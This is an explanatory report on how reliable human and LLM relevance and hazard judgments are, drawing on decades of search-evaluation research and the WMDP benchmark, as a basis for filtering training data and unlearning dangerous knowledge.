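# How reliable automated relevance judgments are for deciding what safety training should target

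## Relevance labels and the ways safety work uses them

A relevance judgment is a label for whether, or how strongly, a document bears on a stated topic or question. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, have collected such labels from people since about 1960 and use them to evaluate search systems. Developers of large language models now need similar labels when they want a model to lack some dangerous body of knowledge. They have to decide which texts contain that knowledge, and can then either leave those texts out of the training data (data filtering) or change a trained model so that it loses the knowledge (unlearning). In both cases, someone also has to choose test questions that reveal whether the model has the knowledge.

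Safety work needs a narrower label than a topic label. A chapter on how vaccines work and a laboratory protocol for altering a virus both belong to virology, but only the protocol might help somebody cause serious harm. A hazard judgment is a label for whether a text might help in that way. A person who makes topic or hazard judgments is an assessor, and a large language model prompted or trained to replace the assessor is an LLM judge.

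Search research offers decades of evidence on how far to trust such labels, but most of it concerns rankings. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe et al., 2025) summarizes the field's central finding that the order of search systems stays stable even when assessors disagree about individual documents. A filter has to keep or delete each document, so labels that are good enough to compare search engines may still be too poor to decide what goes into a model's training data.

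### Test collections

The standard way to evaluate search systems is with a test collection. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, describe it as a set of documents, a set of information needs called topics, and a set of relevance judgments, or labels, that connect the two. Each system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic, called a run, and a formula scores the run against the labels. The researcher averages each system's scores over all topics and orders the systems from best to worst by their averages, producing the system ranking.

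In the first test collections, people judged every document for every topic, which is only practical when the collection is small. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation campaign organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used pooling for larger collections. The organizers merge the top-ranked documents from many runs into one pool per topic, and an assessor labels the pool. Everything outside the pool counts as not relevant. TREC-8, in 1999, had 50 topics and a collection of about 525,000 newspaper and government documents. The organizers pooled the top 100 documents from 71 runs, and assessors labeled 86,830 documents, between 1,046 and 2,992 per topic. They therefore labeled about a third of one percent of the some 26 million possible pairs of topic and document.

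Drawing documents at random would be simpler but would mostly fail. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) explains in its account of the TREC collection on COVID-19 that relevant documents are so rare that a random sample small enough to judge would be expected to contain none. Pooling works because the search systems select the candidates. Anyone looking for a few hazardous documents in a web crawl has the same problem and also needs a way to select candidates, usually a keyword list or a classifier.

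Relevance labels come in several forms. TREC-8 assessors gave a binary answer and called a document relevant if any part of it was. The 2019 TREC Deep Learning track, which Parry and colleagues re-annotated, has four grades: perfectly relevant, highly relevant, related and non-relevant. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) also lists preference judgments, which pick the more relevant of two documents, and judgments with a written justification. A filter needs a binary answer, so a developer who starts from grades or scores has to choose a cutoff, and that choice trades false positives against false negatives.

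### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Suppose assessors A and B label the same 100 documents:

| | B: relevant | B: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **A: relevant** | 10 | 10 |
| **A: not relevant** | 5 | 75 |

They agree on 85 documents, which sounds good until one notices that 75 of those are documents neither of them wanted. Overlap ignores the shared rejections. It is the number of documents both call relevant, divided by the number that at least one calls relevant:

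$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Both call 10 documents relevant, and at least one calls 25 relevant.  
Overlap = 10 / 25 = 0.40.

Cohen's kappa keeps the shared rejections but subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by luck, given how often each says "relevant". With $p_o$ for the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ for the share expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

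A labels 20% of items "relevant" and B labels 15%, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e$ = 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.71. The observed agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when the target is rare. If two assessors each mark a different one of the 100 documents as relevant, they agree on 98% of the documents, but their overlap is zero and kappa is just below zero.

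Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for messier data. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of assessors, missing labels and graded scales. On a graded scale, it can count confusing neighboring grades as a smaller disagreement than confusing the top grade with the bottom one.

All of these treat the two sets of labels as equals. Precision and recall instead take one set as the truth and grade the other against it. Precision is the share of flagged documents that truly belong to the target; recall is the share of target documents that get flagged. With TP for correctly flagged documents, FP for false positives (flagged, but outside the target) and FN for false negatives (in the target, but missed):

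$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

If we treat A's labels as the truth and B as the filter, B flags 15 documents, 10 of them correctly, so precision is 10 / 15 = 0.67. B finds 10 of the 20 documents in A's target set, so recall is 10 / 20 = 0.50.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.57. Overlap equals F1 / (2 − F1), so an overlap of 0.40 between two people and an F1 of 0.57 for a filter describe the same amount of agreement. This formula makes it possible to compare results from search researchers, who tend to report overlap, with results from people who build filters, who tend to report F1.

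Precision also depends heavily on how common the target is. A judge that catches 95% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half hazardous. On a corpus where one document in a thousand is hazardous, its precision is about 9%, so more than nine in ten of the documents it removes are harmless. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor predictor of how a filter will perform on a web crawl.

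Ranked lists with graded labels are usually scored with nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). Each document gets points for its grade, with fewer points the further down the list it appears. The total is then divided by the total for the best possible ordering, which gives a number between 0 and 1. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a collection for search across languages, uses nDCG@20 as its main score, where the suffix means that only the top 20 documents count. Its pools included at least the top 20 documents from every run so that every scored document had a label.

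Kendall's tau compares two system rankings. Take every pair of systems, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D), and divide the difference by the number of pairs among $n$ systems:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If one set of labels ranks four systems W, X, Y, Z and another ranks them W, Y, X, Z, the rankings agree on 5 of the 6 pairs and reverse one (X and Y), so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

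Tau runs from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Voorhees and colleagues point out that it is coarse when there are few systems, and that swapping two systems with nearly equal scores lowers it as much as swapping a good system with a bad one.

Their own experiment shows that tau can be high even when labels miss relevant documents. They tested whether the TREC-8 pools from 1999 had missed so many relevant documents that modern neural search systems would get unfair scores. New assessors judged 3,842 documents from outside the pools and found 158 relevant ones. Adding these labels hardly changed the ranking of 134 runs. When runs were ranked by mean average precision, which rewards placing relevant documents early, tau was 0.9933, or roughly 30 reversed pairs out of 8,911. The old labels were therefore fine for comparing search systems. But a developer who had used them to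 delete every document on those 50 topics would have left at least 158 behind, and could not have learned this from a tau of 0.99.

### WMDP

Much of the research on removing dangerous knowledge relies on one public resource, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) (Li, Pan and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). It contains collections of text for unlearning experiments and a set of multiple-choice questions.

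The published version has 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. In a preprint, Li and colleagues counted 4,157 questions (1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry) and put the development cost at over $200,000. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

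The questions cover proxy knowledge, meaning facts that are precursors to, neighbors of or components of dangerous knowledge. They leave out the most dangerous facts because a public list of those would help attackers. The hope is that a model that lacks the proxy knowledge also lacks the dangerous knowledge. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-made implementation of the test, presents it as both a measure of hazardous knowledge and a benchmark for unlearning. Although the test has weaknesses, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists parts of it among those that AI labs use.

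The text collections come in pairs, with a forget set covering knowledge a model should lack and a retain set covering knowledge it should keep. The biology forget set has 24,453 papers and the retain set 66,360, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of models trained on filtered data. Cybersecurity also has forget and retain sets. Li and colleagues did no unlearning on chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

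Later studies use these sets as ground truth for measuring filters. A biology paper is in the forget set if someone used it to write a WMDP question, so its label reflects hazard only indirectly. A broad review article that supplied one question gets the same label as a detailed methods paper. The retain set consists of general biology papers, excluding the forget papers and any that matched keywords for the hazardous topics. The keyword step probably removed many of the borderline papers on which assessors would disagree most. If so, the two sets are easier to separate than real training data.

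For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues collected passages from the code-hosting site GitHub by keyword search, had the LLM Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct rate each from 0 to 10, and accepted only those rated 9 or 10. Their prompt asked for more than topical relevance, since it told the model to treat a text as unrelated if it discussed offensive techniques without enough detail to carry them out. The benchmark therefore already included an automated hazard judgment in 2024.

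### What the errors cost

In data filtering, a false positive removes harmless text. Each loss is trivial, but the errors cluster around the target, so the model may end up weak in neighboring subjects such as ordinary biology or medicine. A false negative leaves dangerous text in the training data, and the model may learn from it. The developer can't fix this at the source without retraining the model, and can't recall copies of the weights if it has released them for download. O'Brien and colleagues judged false negatives to be the worse error and designed their main filters to remove too much.

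Unlearning is subject to the same two errors, but through a different mechanism. Li and colleagues warn that a badly specified forget set leads to deleting either too little or too much. If the forget set includes a harmless document, training targets harmless knowledge for removal. Leaving out a hazardous document may do no harm, since the method should generalize from the other examples. But if that document ends up in the retain set, training works to preserve the hazardous knowledge in it.

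Li and colleagues applied their method to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The method also removed too much. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, college biology barely changed (65.3% to 64.6%), but virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9% and computer security from 63.0% to 50.0%. The model lost introductory virology along with the hazardous part. The retain set is a more obvious explanation than mislabeled documents, because it was general Wikipedia text, and Li and colleagues note that with such a set the method can't determine exactly which knowledge to keep. Still, the losses were in the harmless material closest to the target, where errors in the labels would also do the most harm.

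The third use is choosing questions for a dangerous-knowledge test or grading the answers. A harmless question wrongly labeled dangerous makes a model look more dangerous than it is and rewards developers for removing harmless knowledge. If dangerous questions are missing, a low score gives false reassurance. When free-text answers are graded by a model, a grader that accepts wrong answers makes the score too high, and one that rejects correct answers makes it too low.

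Publishing a test can also do harm if it contains sensitive questions. Li and colleagues had domain experts flag such questions, with two further experts checking every item in biology and chemistry, and removed 122 biology questions. In effect, they deliberately accepted false negatives. They then used the removed questions as a private test, and two models scored about the same on it as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for the sensitive ones, though it covers only one subject and one unlearning method.

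### Why people can't label it all

Faggioli and colleagues report that judging the relevance of more than 86,000 documents for TREC-8 took over 700 assessor hours and cost about $15,000, or around 29 seconds and 17 cents per document. The main pretraining set of O'Brien and colleagues has 409,935,485 documents. At the TREC-8 rate, having one assessor judge each document once would take about 3.3 million hours, or some 1,650 working years, and cost around $71 million. By comparison, the computing contract for all of the project's pretraining runs was $476,000.

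This estimate is probably too low. TREC-8 assessors read news and government documents, whereas few people can tell whether a virology paper would help an attacker, let alone in half a minute. Prices have also risen since 1999. Having two people judge each document to measure their agreement would double the cost.

A simple first screen can leave a large amount of text to review. In the O'Brien project, a keyword list cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents without further review, but the remaining 8.42% came to 34.5 million documents, or roughly 280,000 hours of reading.

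By comparison, the project's full automated filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and building and running the filter used less than 1% of the computation used to train a model. The large model in the pipeline, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled only about 75,000 web documents, and a much smaller classifier learned from these and the WMDP papers. The classifier could therefore learn any consistent mistake Llama made and repeat it across millions of documents that no person or large model has read.

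## What happens when different people judge the same documents

Developers usually check an automated label by comparing it with a person's. But if two people often disagree about the same document, a model that disagrees with one of them may still judge as well as the other. Search researchers have known about such disagreement since the 1950s and worried that it would make their rankings of search systems meaningless.

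### Early experiments

The first attempt to compare two search methods failed because the two groups running it disagreed about which documents were relevant. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) recounts how a US military agency and a private company each indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for the same 98 requests and judged the results. Even after the groups reconsidered each other's choices, their rate of agreement was only 30.9%, and the test ended there.

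People also change their own judgments over time. In 1964, Resnick and Savage asked 46 technical professionals which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, and asked again a month later. The group that read full documents repeated its earlier judgments 54% of the time, compared with 70% for the group that saw only citations, so reading more text apparently doesn't guarantee more consistent labels.

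Saracevic warns that studies of how different people judge the same documents are hard to compare because each measured agreement differently. As a tentative rule, he puts the overlap between different kinds of judges at around 30%. The overlap is higher among people with more expertise and falls with each added judge.

Lesk and Salton (1968) tested whether disagreement between judges changes how search methods rank. Eight people wrote 48 queries for a collection of 1,268 abstracts on library science. Each judged the abstracts for their own queries and then for six queries that somebody else had written. The overlap between the two sets of labels was 0.30. Lesk and Salton then scored three search methods against four sets of labels: the query writers' labels, the other judges' labels, only the documents both had marked relevant, and every document either had marked relevant. The three methods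 came out in the same order each time. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because three methods have only six possible orders.

Cleverdon (1970) compared more systems, 19 ways of indexing a collection, using labels from three aerodynamics experts who re-judged documents for 42 questions. The new rankings correlated with the original one at 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94. Burgin (1992) found an overlap of 0.49, higher than Lesk and Salton's, and the order of the systems again held.

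### Voorhees's experiments

These results didn't convince Harter (1996). In *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, he argued that the effects of disagreement on test results were "almost completely unstudied" and that researchers could no longer assume they were small. He knew of the earlier experiments but mostly dismissed them because they had so little to do with real users.

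Voorhees (1998) answered part of this criticism with a much larger test on the TREC collections, and Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, gave the full account. In TREC-4, the person who wrote a topic was its primary assessor. Two secondary assessors re-judged a sample of up to 200 documents that the primary assessor had called relevant and up to 200 that the primary assessor had rejected. A NIST slide on the design, *Experiment 1*, gives the number of assessors as 14. The overlap with the primary assessor's labels was 0.42 for one set of secondary labels and 0.49 for the other.

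Three complete sets of labels would allow only three rankings. Voorhees got many more by mixing them:

1. For each of 48 topics, pick one of the three assessors at random and use that person's labels.
2. Score every search system with the resulting mixture and rank the systems.
3. Repeat with 100,000 different mixtures.

Each of the 3<sup>48</sup> possible mixtures (about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup>) is a label set that NIST might have produced by assigning its assessors differently. NIST's *Consistency* reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between the rankings. For the 33 systems that searched the full collection, this corresponds to about 16 reversed pairs out of 528.

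The mixtures also show which pairs of systems are unstable. Let $B_{ij}$ be the number of mixtures in which system $i$ scores higher than system $j$, and $n$ the number of mixtures. The swap probability is

$$\text{swap}(i,j) = \frac{\min(B_{ij}, B_{ji})}{n}$$

If one system wins in 90,000 of 100,000 mixtures, the swap probability is 0.10. At the maximum of 0.5, either system is equally likely to win, depending on the choice of assessors.

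For TREC-6, the second set of labels came from a University of Waterloo team whose members had a different background from NIST's assessors and chose documents through their own searches. The overlap was lower, at about 0.33, but the comparison of systems was essentially the same. NIST later applied the method to question-answering systems, and its *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a mean tau of 0.963.

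Assessors disagree far more on some topics than the averages suggest. A set of course notes, *26-Sep Voorhees. Variations in relevance judgments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2013), quotes the paper on topic 219, where the primary assessor judged 133 documents relevant. One secondary assessor rejected 78 of them. The other rejected all 133 and judged only one other document relevant. Depending on which assessor's labels a developer used, a filter for this topic could delete 133 documents or just one.

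Even the overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 are probably too high. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) points out that the secondary assessors saw about 91% of the documents the primary assessor had accepted but only 14% of those the primary assessor had rejected, so they had few chances to accept a rejected document. Extrapolated to the whole pool, the overlaps fall to 0.295 and 0.350. Checking a filter mainly on the documents it flagged will overestimate agreement in the same way.

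### The ceiling on precision and recall

If a search system returned exactly the documents that one assessor judged relevant, and another assessor's labels were used to score it, its precision and recall would both be about 65%. Voorhees called this a practical upper bound on retrieval performance, because it is the level at which humans agree with one another.

Precision and recall of 0.65 give an F1 of 0.65, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.48, near the top of the range measured on the sample. The estimates for the whole pool suggest a lower maximum. Measured against the primary assessor, one secondary assessor would have a precision of about 47% and a recall of 51%, and the other would have a precision of about 40% and a recall of 62%.

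When a developer tests a filter against one expert's labels, a score of 65% might mean that the filter is bad, or that it does as well as a second expert would.

However, Cormack and Grossman (2017) note in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* that methods which learn from an assessor's feedback have exceeded this ceiling, scoring well above 65% on both measures. They treat a human label as fallible, indirect evidence of relevance. In their view, once scores are high, the usual test mostly measures whether a system reproduces the flaws in the reference labels. A filter can therefore score above the human ceiling by learning one expert's habits, which is of little use if those habits are mistaken.

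### The 2025 re-annotation

Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track, where judging is harder. TREC-4 topics came with a one-sentence description of what the searcher wanted, and TREC-6 topics also had a paragraph explaining what counted as relevant. The 2019 topics are bare Bing queries, and assessors grade short passages on a four-point scale. Eight retrieval researchers, two per topic, re-judged passages for 43 topics. They saw every passage originally graded above "non-relevant" and a sample of the rest.

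| Experiment | Labels | Overlap | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton | yes/no | 0.30 | – |
| Burgin | yes/no | 0.49 | – |
| Voorhees | yes/no | 0.36 | 0.890 |
| Parry and colleagues | four grades | 0.15 | 0.897 |

Parry and colleagues list these figures. Their figures for Voorhees are lower than NIST's for TREC-4, possibly because they also include TREC-6.

The overlap of 0.15 is low mostly because the scale is finer. Two people who both find a passage relevant still count as disagreeing if one labels it "highly" relevant and the other "perfectly" relevant. When Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to yes or no, overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48, about what Voorhees had found. Even on the yes/no labels, Cohen's kappa between the original and new annotators was only around 0.3.

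Some of the disagreement came from how annotators interpreted the queries. For a query about types of speech disorder in cerebral palsy, one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the definitions, and rejected nearly everything. Other disagreements were subtler. For a query asking whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in the main part of Paris, two annotators both wanted the distance or travel time and had similar standards for the top grades. But one accepted passages that said only that the airport is near Paris, and the other rejected them.

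Clearer instructions may not reduce disagreement between annotators. Parry and colleagues gave annotators written descriptions of the intent behind three queries, and concluded that the query's wording affected agreement more than which description people had read. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* also cites a 2012 experiment in which more detailed instructions didn't reduce assessor errors. Both findings concern search topics, but they give reason to doubt that a longer definition of "hazardous" would by itself make labelers agree.

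The rankings again stayed similar overall, with a tau of 0.897 for random mixtures of all the annotators and 0.879 for combinations of only the new ones. But some systems moved a lot, especially those built on large language models or trained to imitate them, while traditional keyword systems mostly kept their places. Runs in which GPT-4o reordered the results of BM25, a standard keyword formula, fell significantly in rank under the new labels. Runs in which it reordered the results of a neural search system were steadier.

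Parry and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is overfitting. Researchers have used the 2019 labels for years to choose and improve their systems, so the systems may have adapted to the original assessors' opinions. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because some of the changes could also come from GPT-4o's sensitivity to the order in which it receives documents.

They then measured a human ceiling by treating the new annotators as a search system. They sorted each topic's passages by the mean of the two new grades and scored this ordering against the original labels, which gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81. The best automatic systems score between 0.78 and 0.80, so this collection can no longer be used to distinguish them from people. A system that scores well above 0.81 has probably learned the original assessors' quirks.

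That parity holds only at the top of the list. If only labeled passages are counted, the first 100 in the human ordering included 86% of the relevant ones, compared with 67% to 69% for the neural systems. The humans had an advantage because they had read all the candidates. Still, a developer who wants to remove a whole body of knowledge needs high recall, and a good nDCG@10 is weak evidence of that.

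### Why rankings hold

Lesk and Salton noticed that people disagreed mostly about documents far down the ranked lists. Documents at the top tend to resemble the query closely, which makes them easier to judge, and most scoring formulas give them the most weight. Voorhees similarly explained that borderline documents generally rank below the ones everybody accepts, so changing their labels has little effect on the relative scores. Rankings of systems also use averages over many topics, where errors in opposite directions cancel.

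Errors that affect all systems alike matter even less. If a strict assessor rejects half of the relevant documents, every system's score may change, but the order can stay the same. A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Write the score of system $s$ on topic $t$ as

$$m_{s,t} + b_t + e_{s,t}$$

where $m_{s,t}$ is the score averaged over all possible assessors, $b_t$ is a shift that this assessor's labels give to every system, and $e_{s,t}$ is what remains. Over $T$ topics, the difference between the average scores of systems 1 and 2 is

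$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (m_{1,t} - m_{2,t}) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (e_{1,t} - e_{2,t})$$

The shared shift $b_t$ has dropped out. If the remaining errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10, the second term has a standard deviation of $0.10\sqrt{2/T}$, or 0.02 for 50 topics. Assuming a normal distribution, two systems that are truly 0.05 apart would swap places less than 1% of the time, while two that are 0.01 apart would swap about 31% of the time.

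A filter gets no such help, because an error on one document doesn't cancel an error on another.

### When rankings change

The model above assumes that errors are independent and don't favor particular systems. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) found that real errors have patterns. In large-scale crowd labeling, judgments varied with the time of day, the day of the week and fatigue. Earlier information also pulled later judgments toward it, an effect called anchoring. Averaging over more topics won't remove an error that most assessors share.

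Carterette and Soboroff, in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, simulated assessors who make significant and systematic errors. Average scores were robust, but the errors could have a large effect on rankings. Liberal assessors, who accept too many documents as relevant, disrupted the rankings, while conservative ones, who accept too few, left them stable. This is probably because irrelevant documents far outnumber relevant ones. In the TREC-4 pools, about 8% of documents were relevant, so an assessor who wrongly accepted one in ten of the rest would add more false relevant documents than there were true ones.

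Expertise makes a difference too. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared three classes of judge. "Gold" judges were experts who had written the topics, "silver" judges were experts who hadn't, and "bronze" judges had neither written the topics nor had expertise in them. Agreement between the classes was low, which led to small but consistent differences in the systems' scores and rankings. Such differences may be tolerable in a search experiment, but they are a reason not to assume that non-experts can stand in for experts. The same question of substitution arises when an LLM judge replaces both.

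Disagreement also matters more when a topic has few relevant documents. If there is only one, moving it from first to second place halves a system's average precision, so a single changed label can decide the result for that topic. Rankings are also less reliable when people helped to produce the results. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* notes that when a legal search track at TREC corrected its assessors' errors, the relative scores changed a lot. The systems there relied heavily on human judgments of their own, so their scores could depend on whether the people who built a result agreed with the people who graded it.

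Finally, two assessors may be answering different questions. A later NIST talk repeats that comparative results are stable across assessors, but adds that different grades of relevance "are actually different". If one person marks everything about viruses as relevant and another marks only what would help an attacker, the re-judging experiments give no reason to expect their labels to be interchangeable.

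### A stable ranking without a stable set

Suppose a collection has ten documents. Assessor A calls documents 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 relevant, and assessor B calls 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 relevant. They share three documents out of the seven that at least one of them chose, so overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Three search systems each return four documents:

| Documents returned | Relevant according to A | Relevant according to B |
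|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 8, 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 1 |

Both assessors' judgments rank the systems in the same order, so Kendall's tau is 1. The scores are also identical, because the top system returned one document that only A judged relevant (4) and one that only B judged relevant (6).

Suppose a developer deletes every document A called relevant. Documents 6 and 7 stay, although B calls them relevant, and documents 4 and 5 are gone, although B would have kept them. If B is right, the developer has missed 40% of the documents it should have deleted, and 40% of its deletions were mistakes, but it could not have detected either problem from the ranking.

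The TREC-4 data look much the same. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* estimates that, of every 1,000 pooled documents, the primary assessor would call 82 relevant, one of the secondary assessors would call 90 relevant, and both would agree on only 42 of these. A cautious developer who deletes every document that either assessor called relevant would remove 130, and one who deletes only those that both called relevant would remove 42. Voorhees built label sets both ways, and the systems ranked almost identically under each. A high tau therefore doesn't help a developer choose between the two rules, although one removes about three times as many documents.

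*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* describes a 2001 experiment in which Soboroff and colleagues assigned relevance to documents at random and still got a ranking of retrieval systems that correlated moderately with the ranking based on human judgments. Random labels would be useless, though, for deciding which documents a filter should delete.

People who judge the same documents differently may disagree more about where to set the cutoff for relevance than about which documents are more relevant. In a 1967 study, Rees and Schultz had seven groups, from medical students to researchers, judge documents on diabetes. Agreement on relevance within the groups ranged from 40% to 58%, yet the groups agreed almost perfectly on the relative order of the documents. If this also holds for hazardous text, it would help to collect graded scores and choose the cutoff openly, instead of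 leaving each labeler to choose one. But people who agree on the order may still disagree about where the cutoff should be.

Search researchers can avoid the problem because they only need to compare systems. In the slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees stresses that a system's absolute score isn't meaningful and changes with the assessor. But a filter's precision and recall are absolute scores. A filter that removed exactly the documents the primary TREC-4 assessors called relevant would have 100% recall by their labels, but only about 47% by one set of secondary labels and 40% by the other.

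## Comparisons of LLM judges with human assessors

Researchers test an LLM judge much as Voorhees tested her secondary assessors, by having it re-judge documents that people have already labeled. With the better models, ranking retrieval systems by the LLM's labels usually gives about the same order as ranking them by the human labels. The two rankings are about as similar as those from two human assessors, with a Kendall's tau near 0.9, but agreement on single documents is only moderate.

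### How an LLM judge works

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, describe an open-source tool that reproduces a labeling method Microsoft developed for its search engine Bing. It works as follows:

1. A program inserts one query and one passage into a prompt. The prompt defines four grades: 0 if the passage has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it seems related but gives no answer, 2 if it has some answer, perhaps an unclear or buried one, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and answers it exactly.
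2. The prompt tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted, rate how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy it is, and combine these into one grade.
3. The model, GPT-4o in the original version, returns the grade without an explanation.
4. Once the program has done this for every pair of query and passage that a person judged, the researchers compare the labels one by one and compute Cohen's kappa.
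5. They score every search system twice, once with each set of labels, and compute tau between the two rankings.

The prompt contains no example judgments, and the model gets no extra training for the task. Upadhyay and colleagues tried it on five years of the TREC Deep Learning track and ranked the systems by nDCG@10:

| Track | Kappa, four grades | Kappa, yes/no | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
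| 2019 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2020 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 2021 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 2022 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 2023 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

For the yes/no column, grades 2 and 3 count as relevant. The kappa of 0.50 for 2019 is higher than the roughly 0.3 that Parry and colleagues found between the original assessors and new human annotators on the same collection. But Parry's annotators saw only a sample of the rejected passages, which affects kappa. The 2019 labels had also been public for years, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training.

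GPT-4o gave the same grade as the assessors to about 75% of the passages they had graded irrelevant, 50% of those graded related, 30% of those graded highly relevant and 45% of those graded perfectly relevant. Some of these disagreements may be human errors. For a query about the daily life of Thai people, an assessor had given a high grade to a passage on the design of the Thai flag, and Upadhyay and colleagues thought the model's lower grade was more accurate. They found such cases by spot-checking, so it isn't clear how common they are.

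### From GPT-3.5 to routine use

In early 2023, Faggioli and colleagues tested two models as relevance judges, using short, untuned prompts. On 1,000 topic-document pairs from TREC-8, GPT-3.5 agreed with human assessors on 90% of the documents they had judged not relevant, but on only 47% of those they had judged relevant. A filter that used these labels would have missed more than half of the documents it was meant to find.

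Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 re-judge all 10,828 labeled passages from the 2021 Deep Learning track, for $111.90. On yes/no labels, the kappa between GPT-3.5 and the human assessors was 0.26. If we treat the human labels as correct, the reported counts give GPT-3.5 a precision of 53% and a recall of 42%. The run that ranked first under the human labels also ranked first under GPT-3.5's labels.

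Thomas, Spielman and others at Microsoft reported that Bing had used LLMs alongside expert labelers for most of its offline measurements since late 2022, and that the models were as accurate as human labelers. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) fault the published test for using a 20-year-old collection, whose labels might have been in the model's training data, and a version of GPT-4 that nobody outside the company could use.

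LLMs can also fill gaps in human labels. *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation* (Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin, 2024) deleted 90% of the relevant labels from three collections and used GPT-3.5 to replace them. The resulting rankings had a tau of 0.92 to 0.93 with the originals, compared with 0.51 to 0.72 when the unlabeled documents were counted as non-relevant. However, people had judged every one of those documents relevant, so the experiment could hardly test whether the model labels non-relevant documents as relevant.

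### The TREC 2024 comparison

Upadhyay and colleagues avoided the problem of old labels by running UMBRELA alongside NIST's assessors in a live evaluation, the TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search for passages and write an answer from them. The organizers collected queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline in the summer of 2024, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen any labels for them. The evaluation covered 77 runs from 19 teams, with 301 topics and a collection of 113.5 million passages. The top 20 passages from each run went into the judging pools.

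The assessors chose which topics to judge and worked in one of three ways:

- **Fully manual (27 topics):** they judged the whole pool without help.
- **Filtered (29 topics):** UMBRELA first removed the passages it had graded 0, and the assessors judged the rest without seeing its grades.
- **Post-edited (30 topics):** UMBRELA removed the same kind of passages, but the assessors saw its grades for the rest and could change them.

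UMBRELA also labeled all 301 topics on its own. On the 27 fully manual topics, its labels and the assessors' labels ranked the runs as follows:

| Measure | Tau, scores averaged over topics | Tau per topic, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall@100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

Recall@100 is the share of a topic's relevant passages that a run places in its top 100. The 77 runs form 2,926 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.890 means that the two sets of labels order about 160 pairs differently, and a tau of 0.553 means that they order about 650 differently. Much of the agreement therefore comes from averaging over topics. When Upadhyay and colleagues drew random thirds of the 27 topics, the mean tau for nDCG@20 fell from 0.89 to 0.77. A developer who wants to remove one body of knowledge has, in effect, a single topic, and so cannot average over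 many.

The assessors were stricter than UMBRELA. On average, they gave 84 passages per topic a grade of 2 or 3, while UMBRELA gave those grades to 110. Even if UMBRELA's 110 included all 84, the other 26 would be false positives, so its precision was at most 76%. If grade 1 also counts as relevant, the averages are 157 and 225, and the maximum precision is 70%.

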